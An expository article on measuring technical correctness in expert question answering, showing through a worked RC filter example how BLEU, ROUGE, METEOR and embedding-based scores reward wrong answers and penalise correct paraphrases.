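# Measuring technical correctness in expert question answering: the limits of similarity metrics and the design of domain rubrics

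## What has to be measured when an expert question is answered?

Question answering evaluation is the branch of language technology concerned with judging how good answers are. When a question asks for a date or a name, a program can check the reply against a short list of acceptable answers. Specialists seldom ask such questions. When an engineer or a lawyer asks a language model a question, the model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, returns a sentence, a paragraph or a whole report, and someone has to decide whether the content is right. Developers have to make the same decision thousands of times whenever they compare two models.

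The most direct method is to ask an expert rater, a person trained in the field who judges answers or writes the criteria for judging them. Expert time is expensive, so evaluators often have an expert write or approve one reference answer and then compare each candidate answer (the answer under test) with it. A similarity metric automates this comparison by computing how alike the two texts are. Perplexity, another automated score, needs no reference answer and measures how unexpected a text is according to a language model. Many evaluators now use model graders, language models that judge answers, often with a rubric (an explicit set of criteria). *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 recent benchmarks for long research answers, all of which rely on a model grader.

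Each of these scores is a substitute for an expert's judgment. A score is valid to the degree that it measures what its users want to measure. For an expert question, that is first of all whether the answer is technically correct.

### A question about a filter

One basic electronics question is, "What is the cutoff frequency of a low-pass filter made from a 10 kΩ resistor and a 100 nF capacitor, and what happens above it?"

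A low-pass filter lets slow variations in a voltage through and weakens fast ones. In the simplest version the input voltage drives a resistor and a capacitor in series, and the output is the voltage across the capacitor. The two parts divide the input voltage between them. A capacitor opposes alternating current less and less as the frequency rises, so its share of the voltage shrinks. Cimbala (2009), in *Filters*, a set of engineering lecture notes, works out that share, called the gain, for a signal of frequency f:

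gain = output voltage / input voltage = 1 / √(1 + (f / f_cutoff)²), where f_cutoff = 1 / (2πRC)

Here R is 10,000 ohms and C is 0.0000001 farads, so RC is 0.001 seconds, and 1 / (2π × 0.001) is about 159 Hz. The filter weakens the signal gradually as frequency rises. It passes 70.7% of the input voltage at 159 Hz, about 10% at ten times that frequency, and about 1% at a hundred times.

Suppose an expert has approved this reference answer: "The cutoff frequency is about 159 Hz and signals above it are attenuated." We then receive three candidate answers.

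- **Answer A:** "The cutoff frequency is about 159 kHz and signals above it are attenuated."
- **Answer B:** "Use 1/(2πRC), which gives roughly 160 Hz; higher frequencies are weakened."
- **Answer C:** "The cutoff frequency is about 159 Hz and signals above it are not attenuated."

Before reading on, rank the three from best to worst, and note how large the gaps between them seem.

### Why free text is hard to score

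An engineer would accept Answer B, even though it has a different structure from the reference, rounds the number and says "weakened" where the expert wrote "attenuated". They would also accept a cutoff of 1,000 radians per second, which is the same frequency in another unit, or a reply that calls 159 Hz "the −3 dB point". No expert could list every acceptable wording in advance.

Very small changes, on the other hand, can make an answer useless. The extra letter in Answer A moves the cutoff by a factor of a thousand. Someone who trusted it would expect a 10 kHz signal to pass through the filter almost untouched, but by Cimbala's formula only about 1.6% of the voltage gets through. Answer C has the right number but denies what a low-pass filter does. Which answer is worse depends on what the asker needs, and cannot be determined from the wording of the answers. A wrong cutoff ruins a design,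 while Answer C may do a beginner more harm, although the words "low-pass" in the question give some warning.

The third difficulty is that few people can tell whether an answer is correct. Answer A reads well to anyone who does not do the calculation. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, from biology to law, to choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices. One expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly said that blood thinners break clots down. The researchers then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that non-expert crowdworkers had written for an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Experts also named completeness as a deciding factor 12 times, against 6 for the crowdworkers, who relied more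 on conciseness and specific detail. Part of the gap may come from the format, since the two groups judged answers to different questions and the experts' explanations were about three times as long. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction, because people tend to judge answers on the qualities they are able to assess.

Expert evaluation takes time and money. The experts hired by Xu and colleagues reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and 260 judgments cost $845. A good reference answer seems to shorten the work. Annotators in *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) had an expert-checked reference to compare against, and each comparison took around seven minutes. The two studies used different questions and answers, though, which may also explain some of the difference.

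### Four qualities of an answer

Four qualities matter most in an answer to an expert question. For each one, it is easy to write an answer to the filter question that fails on that quality but does well enough on the other three.

| Quality | What it asks | An answer that fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Are the statements true? | "About 500 Hz; the filter weakens signals above that." |
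| Completeness | Does the answer cover everything the question asks? | "About 159 Hz." |
| Relevance | Does the answer keep to the question? | "About 159 Hz; the filter weakens signals above that. Ceramic capacitors are cheap and come in many sizes." |
| Fluency | Is the language clear and grammatical? | "Cutoff 159 Hz about is, above signal go weak." |

Researchers often call correctness "factuality" or "accuracy", and Hwang and colleagues measure completeness as "answer recall", the fraction of necessary points that an answer covers. They score relevance separately, as the fraction of paragraphs that directly address the question, because the research systems they studied strayed off topic more often than they invented facts. An answer can raise its recall by including everything that might count, but the padding lowers its relevance score.

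Above all, evaluators need to measure correctness separately from fluency. Machine translation researchers, who have the longest experience with this, distinguish fluency from adequacy, which is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source text. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, examined five sets of translations in which human annotators had marked every error. In 26% to 33% of the comparisons between two translation systems, one system was ahead on adequacy and the other on fluency. A single score can rank only one of them first. Fluency is also much less useful for telling good answers from bad ones with current language models. Fan and colleagues told their annotators to concentrate on factuality and completeness because almost all the answers they had collected were fluent.

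When people say which answer they prefer, correctness can have little influence on their choice. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, scored pairs of answers on nine qualities and fitted a statistical model that predicts from those scores which answer people had chosen. Coherence, meaning how logically an answer's parts fit together, received a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factuality 0.05. The low weight for factuality may partly reflect weaknesses in the program that checked the facts, and about 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where readers' votes stood in for preferences. Even so, a metric could predict these preferences well while almost ignoring whether the answers were true.

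Even experts who agree on the facts in two answers can disagree about which is better, because they value different qualities. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to rank answers overall and to rate each quality separately. One expert's rankings followed relevance and recall, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the claims.

### How to test a score against human judgment

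Researchers test a metric by collecting human judgments of a set of answers, computing the metric for the same answers and checking how well the two match. Suppose an expert gives each of four answers to another question a mark out of ten, and a metric scores the same answers between 0 and 1.

| | Expert | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Answer 2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
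| Answer 4 | 2 | 0.3 |

The metric reverses the first two answers but otherwise matches the expert's order. *Correlation* measures this match on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (perfect), with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and here it is 0.91. Spearman's uses only the rank orders and is 0.80. Kendall's compares the answers in pairs. Four answers make six pairs, and the metric orders five of them as the expert does and reverses one, so Kendall's correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

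The same eight numbers thus yield a correlation of 0.91, 0.80 or 0.67, depending on the type of correlation, so a figure quoted without its type is hard to interpret. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, points out that researchers have also validated metrics on different tasks and datasets, with human judgments of uneven quality, and that later studies have often found inconsistent correlations or none.

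It also matters whether the test concerns single answers or whole systems, because averaging over many answers cancels out much of the error. When Hwang and colleagues compared a model grader's scores with expert preferences, Kendall's correlation was 0.40 for the ranking of systems and 0.25 for individual answers. The weaker agreement on individual answers is acceptable for a developer choosing between two products, but not for an engineer who wants to know whether a particular answer about a filter is right.

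*Pairwise accuracy* is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs in which the metric and the human judge prefer the same member, so in the example it is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Tossing a coin would score about 50%. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) argued for using it in machine translation because people mostly use a metric to decide which of two systems is better, and because the scales of some metrics shifted between language pairs, which made correlations over the pooled data misleading.

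The weakness of pairwise accuracy is that it depends heavily on which pairs are included. BLEU, an old and widely used metric that counts shared word sequences, agreed with human judges on 74.6% of the 3,344 system pairs that Kocmi and colleagues examined. After they removed the pairs in which the human scores showed no clear difference, the same BLEU scores agreed with the judges on 88.2% of the rest.

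Ties also make metrics harder to compare with expert judgments. An expert may find two answers equally good, whereas a metric that computes several decimal places will almost always score one higher. *Ties Matter* (2023) counts a tie as a third possible verdict, which a metric can get right or wrong. The rule for handling ties also affects how much experts appear to agree with one another. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs when one expert's tie and another's preference counted as a disagreement, and on 82.9% when that combination counted as half an agreement.

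*Cohen's kappa* answers a different objection, namely that two judges will agree fairly often by luck. It applies when both sort the same items into categories such as "right" and "wrong". In the notation of *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), which uses it to compare annotations of flaws in academic prose, the formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose that two raters each mark 100 answers, and that each passes 90 and fails 10. Both pass the same 84 answers and both fail the same 4, so they agree on 88%. Chance alone would make them agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is 0.33. Had each rater passed only half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% would have given a kappa of 0.76. The correction bites hardest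 when nearly all the answers are right, and that is the usual situation with a strong model and a moderately hard question.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Labels for the values in between, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are conventions. Xu and colleagues used a version of kappa that also handles more than two raters and found agreement among experts ranging from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Fan and colleagues, whose annotators had a reference answer, report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65.

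None of these statistics measures whether the human judges were right. Two raters who went by fluency alone could reach a high kappa and still pass Answer A. The choice of test answers also affects which metrics score well. Shayegh and colleagues found that the translation systems in the standard test sets differed more in adequacy than in fluency, which favored metrics that track adequacy. By the same reasoning, a set of answers that differ mainly in style will favor a metric that tracks style. If none of those answers contains an error like kHz for Hz, a high correlation is no evidence that the metric would detect one.

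## Why do BLEU and ROUGE miss technical errors?

BLEU and ROUGE, the most common similarity metrics, count the words that a candidate answer shares with a reference answer. Neither contains any information about filters, frequencies or units. Researchers built BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summarization, where this mattered less.

IBM introduced BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to score machine translation. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes its central idea, that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Panels of human raters were too expensive to consult after every change to a system. BLEU took seconds, and developers could reuse the same reference translations. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) followed in 2004 for automatic summaries,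 where the main concern is how much of a human-written summary the machine's version recovers.

BLEU and ROUGE came into use in question answering as answers grew longer. In *Evaluating question answering evaluation*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) describe how datasets moved away from multiple choice and from answers copied out of a passage. The metrics available for free-form answers all relied on shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). Chen and colleagues found that these metrics did well on the datasets of the time but struggled when multiple-choice questions were turned into free-response ones. They warned that relying on these metrics would limit how complex new datasets could be.

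BLEU and ROUGE became common despite this weakness. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) found that BLEU was the most common metric specific to language tasks in the results it analyzed, followed by ROUGE. Recent papers still use both for specialist questions. *ECG-Expert-QA* (2025) applies them to answers about heart disease, and *ProMed* (2025) uses them to compare clinical answers with experts' references. *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), a benchmark for managing health at home, reports both alongside two metrics made for medical text.

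### How BLEU works

BLEU calculates what fraction of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference. This fraction is the n-gram precision, pₙ. The standard version, BLEU-4, uses runs of one, two, three and four words.

BLEU counts each n-gram in an answer at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. This limit, called clipping, keeps repeated words from inflating the score. For example, "Hz" occurs once in the filter reference, so the answer "Hz Hz Hz" gets a single-word precision of 1/3.

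BLEU does not measure recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. Papineni and colleagues wanted to use several reference translations at once, and a good translation picks one of the possible wordings and leaves out the rest. They added a brevity penalty (BP) instead, which lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference. The full formula is

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

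BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

where c is the number of words in the candidate and r the number in the reference. The fourth root makes the second factor a geometric mean, so a single precision of zero reduces the whole score to zero.

Answer A and the reference for the filter question both have 13 words, and they differ only in Answer A's "kHz". Answer A therefore fails to match the reference on one of its 13 single words, two of its 12 word pairs, three of its 11 three-word sequences and four of its 10 four-word sequences. The product of the four precisions is 12/13 × 10/12 × 8/11 × 6/10, or 0.336. The BLEU score is the fourth root of this product, 0.76, with no brevity penalty because the lengths are equal.

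### How ROUGE works

ROUGE-N turns the fraction around and asks how much of the reference the candidate recovers:

ROUGE-N = n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate / all n-grams of the reference

ROUGE-L drops fixed-length runs and uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. From its length come a precision P, a recall R and a combined score F:

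P = LCS / words in the candidate, R = LCS / words in the reference

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

The parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With the usual β = 1, the score is called F1 and equals 2PR / (P + R). Answer A shares a subsequence of 12 words with the reference, so P and R are both 12/13 and F1 is 0.92.

The following table gives the results for all three answers, ignoring capitals and punctuation and treating the formula in Answer B as one word.

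| | Answer A (wrong unit) | Answer B (correct) | Answer C (wrong behavior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 12 of 13 | 2 of 11 | 13 of 14 |
| Matching word pairs | 10 of 12 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 13 |
| Matching runs of three | 8 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 10 of 12 |
| Matching runs of four | 6 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| **BLEU-4** | **0.76** | **0** | **0.86** |
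| Longest common subsequence | 12 words | 2 words | 13 words |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.92 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| **ROUGE-L F1** | **0.92** | **0.17** | **0.96** |

The two wrong answers score far higher than the right one on every metric. Answer B, the right one, shares only "Hz" and "are" with the reference, while Answer C, which is wrong, contains the whole reference plus the word "not".

It is fair to object to Answer B's score of zero, because Papineni and colleagues add up matches over an entire test set before calculating the precisions. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) notes that single-sentence BLEU scores can be meaningless because of such zeros. Many evaluators therefore smooth BLEU by replacing each zero count with a small number, but using 0.1 raises Answer B's score only to 0.02. Adding up counts over many questions also helps little if a model regularly words its answers differently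 from the expert.

Studies of hallucination (fluent but false output from a model) commonly count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.3. Under that rule, Answers A and C pass and Answer B fails. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested the rule on 200 answers to short factual questions, using three people's judgments of each answer. The rule flagged 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Like Answer B, many correct answers failed because of their wording. The sample deliberately included many cases in which ROUGE and a model grader disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

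### What the word counts leave out

Five further answers to the filter question help to separate the causes. Each reuses the reference's wording almost entirely.

| Answer | Correct? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cutoff frequency is about 159 hertz and signals above it are attenuated." | Yes | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| "The cutoff frequency is about 159 Hz and signals above it are amplified." | No | 0.91 | 0.92 |
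| "The cutoff frequency is attenuated and signals above it are about 159 Hz." | No | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| The reference, followed by "It also doubles the input voltage." | No | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| "About 159 Hz and signals above it are attenuated." | Yes | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Both metrics give an answer the same score whether "Hz" is replaced with "hertz", which leaves it correct, or with "kHz", which makes it wrong, because each change replaces one word. Iyyer's lecture slides, *Evaluating text generation* (2024), list among BLEU's drawbacks that it treats all words as equally relevant. In practice, BLEU does weight words by position. A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to four runs of four words and the last word belongs to only one, so "amplified", which reverses the filter's behavior, lowers the score less than the harmless "hertz".

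Answer B fails for another reason. The metrics treat the wording of the expert's one answer as the standard for all good answers. Having only one reference answer is normal in question answering. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) lists ten datasets of free-text answers, from coding help to medical dialogue, and seven of them have a single reference per question. *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) reports the same problem with a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was "All of the above". The phrase does not occur in the reference text, so it scores zero. The paper drops BLEU and ROUGE-L for multiple choice but keeps them for free-text answers, where a correct answer can also share few words with the reference.

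Word order has only a limited effect on the scores. The third answer in the table is nonsense made from the same 13 words as the reference, yet its ROUGE-1 recall and BLEU-1 are both a perfect 1.00. BLEU-1, which *ECG-Expert-QA* uses for its cardiology answers, is a version of BLEU that uses only single words. Longer n-grams lower the score, but the nonsense still gets 0.59 because the phrase "and signals above it are" stays intact.

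Negation is the most serious case for technical content, since one short word can reverse a statement. Answer C adds "not" to the reference but keeps all of its words, so its score barely drops. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) describes the same weakness in summaries and translations, along with low scores for paraphrases. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) compared metric rankings of real translations with human rankings, for sentences with and without negation. BLEU, METEOR and chrF++ agreed with people less well when negation was present, or at best slightly better, and BLEU was the least suitable of the three.

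False additions may lower similarity scores only slightly, and they do not lower recall at all. The fourth answer contains the complete reference plus the false claim that the filter doubles the input voltage, which a resistor and a capacitor in series cannot do. Its ROUGE-1 recall is still 1.00, and would be even if a page of invented claims followed. *ProMed* uses a recall score of this kind to measure how fully clinical answers cover the expert's. BLEU and ROUGE-L F1 do fall with the six extra words, but they would fall by the same amount if those words were "Real components will shift it slightly," which is true and useful.

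Length also affects the scores in ways that have little to do with quality. The last answer in the table is correct and complete, and every n-gram in it matches the reference. But it is four words shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty cuts its BLEU score to 0.64, below Answers A and C. Extra length can also raise a score. *The Illusion of Progress* showed that repetition can shift an answer's ROUGE score without changing its factual content.

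The absolute values are also hard to interpret. For one set of answers about wounds, Yim and colleagues cite a ROUGE-L of 0.50 and a BLEU of 0.12, but neither score measures how many of the answers a doctor would accept. *The illusion of a perfect metric* concludes that overlap metrics are most useful when an answer is short or has to match the reference closely. This applies to part numbers and the exact text of regulations, but usually not to explanations.

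### Attempts to repair the metrics

Collecting more reference answers solves only part of the problem. If the expert also approves Answer B as a reference, Answer B scores 1.00, and similarly worded answers score higher too. But "1,000 radians per second, with the output falling beyond it" is also correct and would still get a BLEU of 0, because it shares no word pair with either reference. Adding more correct references also wouldn't lower Answer A's score of 0.76, because BLEU counts a match with any reference. When Yim and colleagues tested metrics on questions about wounds and skin conditions, ROUGE-L correlated only weakly with doctors' ratings, even though each question had at least two reference answers from doctors.

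METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced in 2005, attacks the wording problem directly. It pairs each word in the candidate with at most one word in the reference. Identical words come first, then words with the same stem, such as "frequency" and "frequencies", then synonyms from a dictionary. It calculates precision P and recall R from these pairs and gives recall much more weight, because Banerjee and Lavie had found that recall tracked human judgments of translations better than precision did. It then groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is a series of words that are adjacent in both texts. More chunks mean more disorder and a larger penalty:

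METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

Suppose the synonym dictionary pairs "about" with "roughly" and "attenuated" with "weakened". Answer B then has five matched words instead of two, so its precision is 5/11, its recall is 5/13, and its score before the penalty is 0.39. The five words form four chunks, and the penalty for this lowers the score to 0.29. This is an improvement for Answer B, and "hertz" would also match "Hz" if the dictionary lists them together. However, Answer A gets 0.92 and Answer C gets 0.99. The scrambled sentence also gets 0.99, because its 13 matched words form only four chunks and the penalty is about 1.5%.

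Better synonym matching can raise the scores of correct paraphrases, but it does not lower the scores of wrong answers that copy the reference's wording. It may also introduce errors in technical fields, where words that are interchangeable in ordinary English often have separate meanings, such as "power" and "energy" in electronics.

Another approach is to give more weight to words that are rare in a large collection of text, since these are often technical. Suppose that "cutoff", "frequency", "159", "Hz", "signals" and "attenuated" each count three times as much as the other seven words in the reference. Answer A then gets 22 of 25 points, or 0.88 instead of 0.92. A much larger weight on "Hz" would widen the gap, but it would lower the score for writing "hertz" just as much. Answer C still gets all 25 points. Its error lies in a very common word, and this weighting makes common words count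 for less. Denkowski and Lavie (2011) added a similar distinction to METEOR, between content words and function words such as "the" and "of", which grammarians usually take to include "not".

Papineni and colleagues also tested a stricter version of this idea in 2002. Their second metric, NEE, counted only named entities, such as people and places. Annotators marked the names in the reference translation, and a program searched for each one in the machine's output. Even names varied in wording, and human translators matched the reference's names only about 80% of the time when translating from Romance languages and about 60% from Arabic and Chinese.

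If we apply the same method to the filter question and require the exact term "159 Hz", Answer A fails, as it should, but Answer B also fails because it rounds to 160, and Answer C passes. A program that converted units and accepted any value within a few percent would grade A and B correctly. However, someone who knows electronics would have to set the tolerance, and the program would still not detect the "not" in Answer C.

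### Copied questions and unrelated answers

The examples so far are short and artificial. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) is the best-known demonstration on real data. It examined the ELI5 dataset, which contains questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and users' paragraph-length answers. A public leaderboard ranked systems on these questions partly by ROUGE-L, using each answer's best match among the available references.

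Krishna and colleagues built a system that took first place on the leaderboard. To check how well a high score indicated a good answer, they scored texts that made no attempt to answer the question, including the question itself copied five times and a randomly chosen answer to a different question. They also scored the human answers by comparing the longest one for each question with the rest. The figures below are ROUGE-L scores for the validation questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

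| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Answer to a random other question | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier system that looks up documents | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another such system | 18.5 |
| The question copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

Copying the question as the answer outscored two question-answering systems, RAG and BART + DPR, and nearly matched the human answers. On the separate test set, the copied question scored 16.9, again beating RAG (14.1) but falling just short of BART + DPR (17.4). For one question about shielding electronics, a random answer about internet "fast lanes" scored 19.4, while the human answer to that question scored 18.6.

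The top of the table is equally misleading. Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of answers, one from their own system and one written by a person, without revealing which was which. ROUGE-L had ranked the system's answers above the human ones, but the volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties. They said that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic.

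In another experiment, the system received random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of the documents it had retrieved. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, partly because at least 81% of the validation questions had a close paraphrase in the training data, so the system could often answer without the documents. But a developer who relied on the score alone would have had no reason to suspect that the system wasn't using the documents.

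ELI5 had about 12 human answers per question, far more than most expert datasets have, but this did not solve the problem. Even the two most similar human answers to a question scored only 26.2 against each other on average. Some of this distance comes from the forum, since people who reply on Reddit can read the earlier answers and may try to add something different. Krishna and colleagues mainly blamed how open-ended the task is. A translation has to follow its source text and a summary has to follow its document, whereas a question like "What causes traffic?" has many good answers with little wording in common. The filter question is narrower, but Answer B shows that even a question with one correct number can be answered in very different words.

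"Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering" concluded that measuring the ROUGE-L overlap between generated answers and references is not a meaningful way to evaluate long-form answers, because it does not separate valid answers from invalid ones. The paper suggested metrics that learn to compare meaning or that check facts, and argued that human evaluation would remain necessary. Human evaluation was also difficult, because many of the volunteers, who were mostly computer science graduate students, did not know the technical subjects well enough to tell whether an answer was correct. They said that experts in each field would be better judges.

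## Why do embedding similarity scores miss technical errors?

BLEU and ROUGE give Answer B low scores partly because they cannot match "weakened" with "attenuated". Embedding similarity scores can match them because they compare embeddings instead of the words themselves. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word or a text, and texts that people use in similar ways get similar lists. Comparing embeddings solves much of the paraphrase problem, but a sentence with a wrong unit or an extra "not" also gets an embedding similar to that of the reference.

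There are two common designs for embedding similarity scores. One turns each text into a single embedding and measures the angle between the two embeddings. The other, BERTScore, compares the texts token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word.

### Cosine similarity between whole texts

An embedding model computes a list of numbers, or vector, for every token and then combines them into one vector for the text, often by averaging. The metric compares the candidate's vector a with the reference's vector b:

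cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| |b|), is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Two entries are enough to show the arithmetic, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products add up to 0, so the similarity is 0.

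Evaluators turn a similarity score into a pass or fail by setting a cutoff and accepting every answer that reaches it. LlamaIndex, a software library for building language model applications, includes an answer grader with a default cutoff of 0.8, according to *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of such cutoffs.

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept a separate vector for each token. The vectors come from BERT or a similar model and depend on the rest of the sentence, so "current" gets one vector in "electric current" and another in "current price". Each token is then paired with its closest counterpart in the other text:

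R = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity to any candidate token

P = average, over the candidate's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity to any reference token

F1 combines the two in the same way as in ROUGE-L. The difference is that a near match now earns partial credit.

Suppose that each of the 12 unchanged words in Answer A has a similarity of 0.98 to its counterpart in the reference (slightly below 1 because the context has changed) and that "kHz" has a similarity of 0.80 to "Hz". Then P, R and F1 are all (12 × 0.98 + 0.80) / 13, or 0.97. Even if the similarity between "kHz" and "Hz" were 0, the score would be 0.90. Answer B could beat 0.97 only if nearly all of its words had an almost perfect match in the reference, which contains no formula.

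Zhang and colleagues offer two optional adjustments. The first gives more weight to rare tokens, using the inverse document frequency:

idf(w) = −log(share of the reference answers that contain w)

With natural logarithms, a word found in 2 of 100 references gets a weight of 3.9, and one found in 90 of 100 gets 0.11. In a test of filter questions, "Hz" would appear in nearly every reference and count for almost nothing in recall. Otherwise, the weighting has the same drawbacks as it does for word overlap. It can give a harmless "hertz" as much weight as a wrong "kHz", and it gives "not" little weight.

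The second adjustment makes the scores easier to read. Unrelated sentences can have a fairly high BERTScore, so Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of a million randomly paired sentences to get a baseline b, and replaced each score s with (s − b) / (1 − b). If b is 0.80, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.85 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. This widens the gap between the scores but doesn't change how the answers rank.

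### What embeddings fix

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the advantage of embeddings with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference. Embeddings can match "foreign" with "imported" without a synonym dictionary. BERTScore should likewise give Answer B credit for "roughly", "frequencies" and "weakened".

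Trivial changes also lower BERTScore less than they lower BLEU. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) replaced every "a" in a set of image captions with a meaningless placeholder. BLEU fell by 53.8% and BERTScore by 12.9%.

The best evidence for BERTScore, apart from its closer match with human ratings of translations, is a test on sentence pairs that share almost all their words. Some pairs are paraphrases. In others, a swap changes the meaning, as when "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a metric scores a random paraphrase above a random non-paraphrase. Guessing gives 0.5. BLEU's AUC was 0.527, and BERTScore's was between 0.685 and 0.693, depending on the variant. On ordinary question pairs from Quora, the metrics' AUCs were closer,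 at 0.707 for BLEU and 0.761 for the standard BERTScore.

This is a clear improvement without any training on paraphrases. But at an AUC of 0.69, a sentence with a different meaning still scores higher than a true paraphrase about three times in ten.

### Why opposites and wrong numbers stay close

Embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, an approach based on the distributional hypothesis. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces the models' trouble with negation to this hypothesis. Opposites occur in similar contexts. Engineers write both "signals above it are attenuated" and "signals above it are amplified", so "attenuated" and "amplified" end up with similar vectors.

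The way whole-text embedding models are trained adds to the problem. A common method uses pairs of related texts and adjusts the model so that the embeddings in each pair move closer together and away from those of other texts in the same batch. Those other texts are usually about something else, so the model can do well by encoding the topic and seldom has to separate a sentence from its negation.

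*The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that in models that link text to sound recordings, adding or removing a negation moved the text's embedding less than replacing one of the sounds it mentioned. The effect should be similar for the filter question, because Answer C is about the same filter, frequency and signals as the reference, and a single vector mostly encodes this shared subject matter.

The vector may still encode the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which studied models that link text to images, found that "not" shifts the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of the embedding's length. For two vectors of equal length, a shift of that size corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.31²/2, or 0.95. The score is this high because cosine similarity combines the shift with everything that stayed the same.

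Models also often split numbers into pieces, so that "3.56" becomes "3", "." and "56", and no single token represents the quantity. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared sentences of the form "Revenue increased by 4%". BERTScore rated 4% as more similar to 40% (0.976) than to 3.56% (0.964). According to the researchers, "4" pairs with "40", which looks similar, while "3.56" leaves extra pieces to match.

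An error lowers the score even less in a longer answer. In the calculation for Answer A, the wrong unit lowered the score by about 0.014. In an answer ten times as long, the same error would lower the score by about 0.0014, although an engineer following either answer would build the same faulty filter.

### Tests on numbers and units

The first stress tests found individual errors that similarity metrics failed to penalize. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that deletes or replaces one token of a good translation at a time, always choosing the change that BERTScore penalizes least. The program often changed numbers, pronouns and articles. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%, changing "he" to "they" raised it by 0.17%, and changing "a" to "an" raised it by 0.37%. When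 the researchers turned these substitutions into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, BERTScore missed the errors in only some of the sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that it usually misses them.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues changed a number in sentences from company filings, financial news and social media, then checked whether BERTScore gave a higher score to the variant whose number was closest to the original than to the one whose number was farthest. It did 92% of the time for random changes and 83% for changes made by rule, such as an extra decimal or a shift in scale. FinBERT, a model trained further on financial text, did no better overall.

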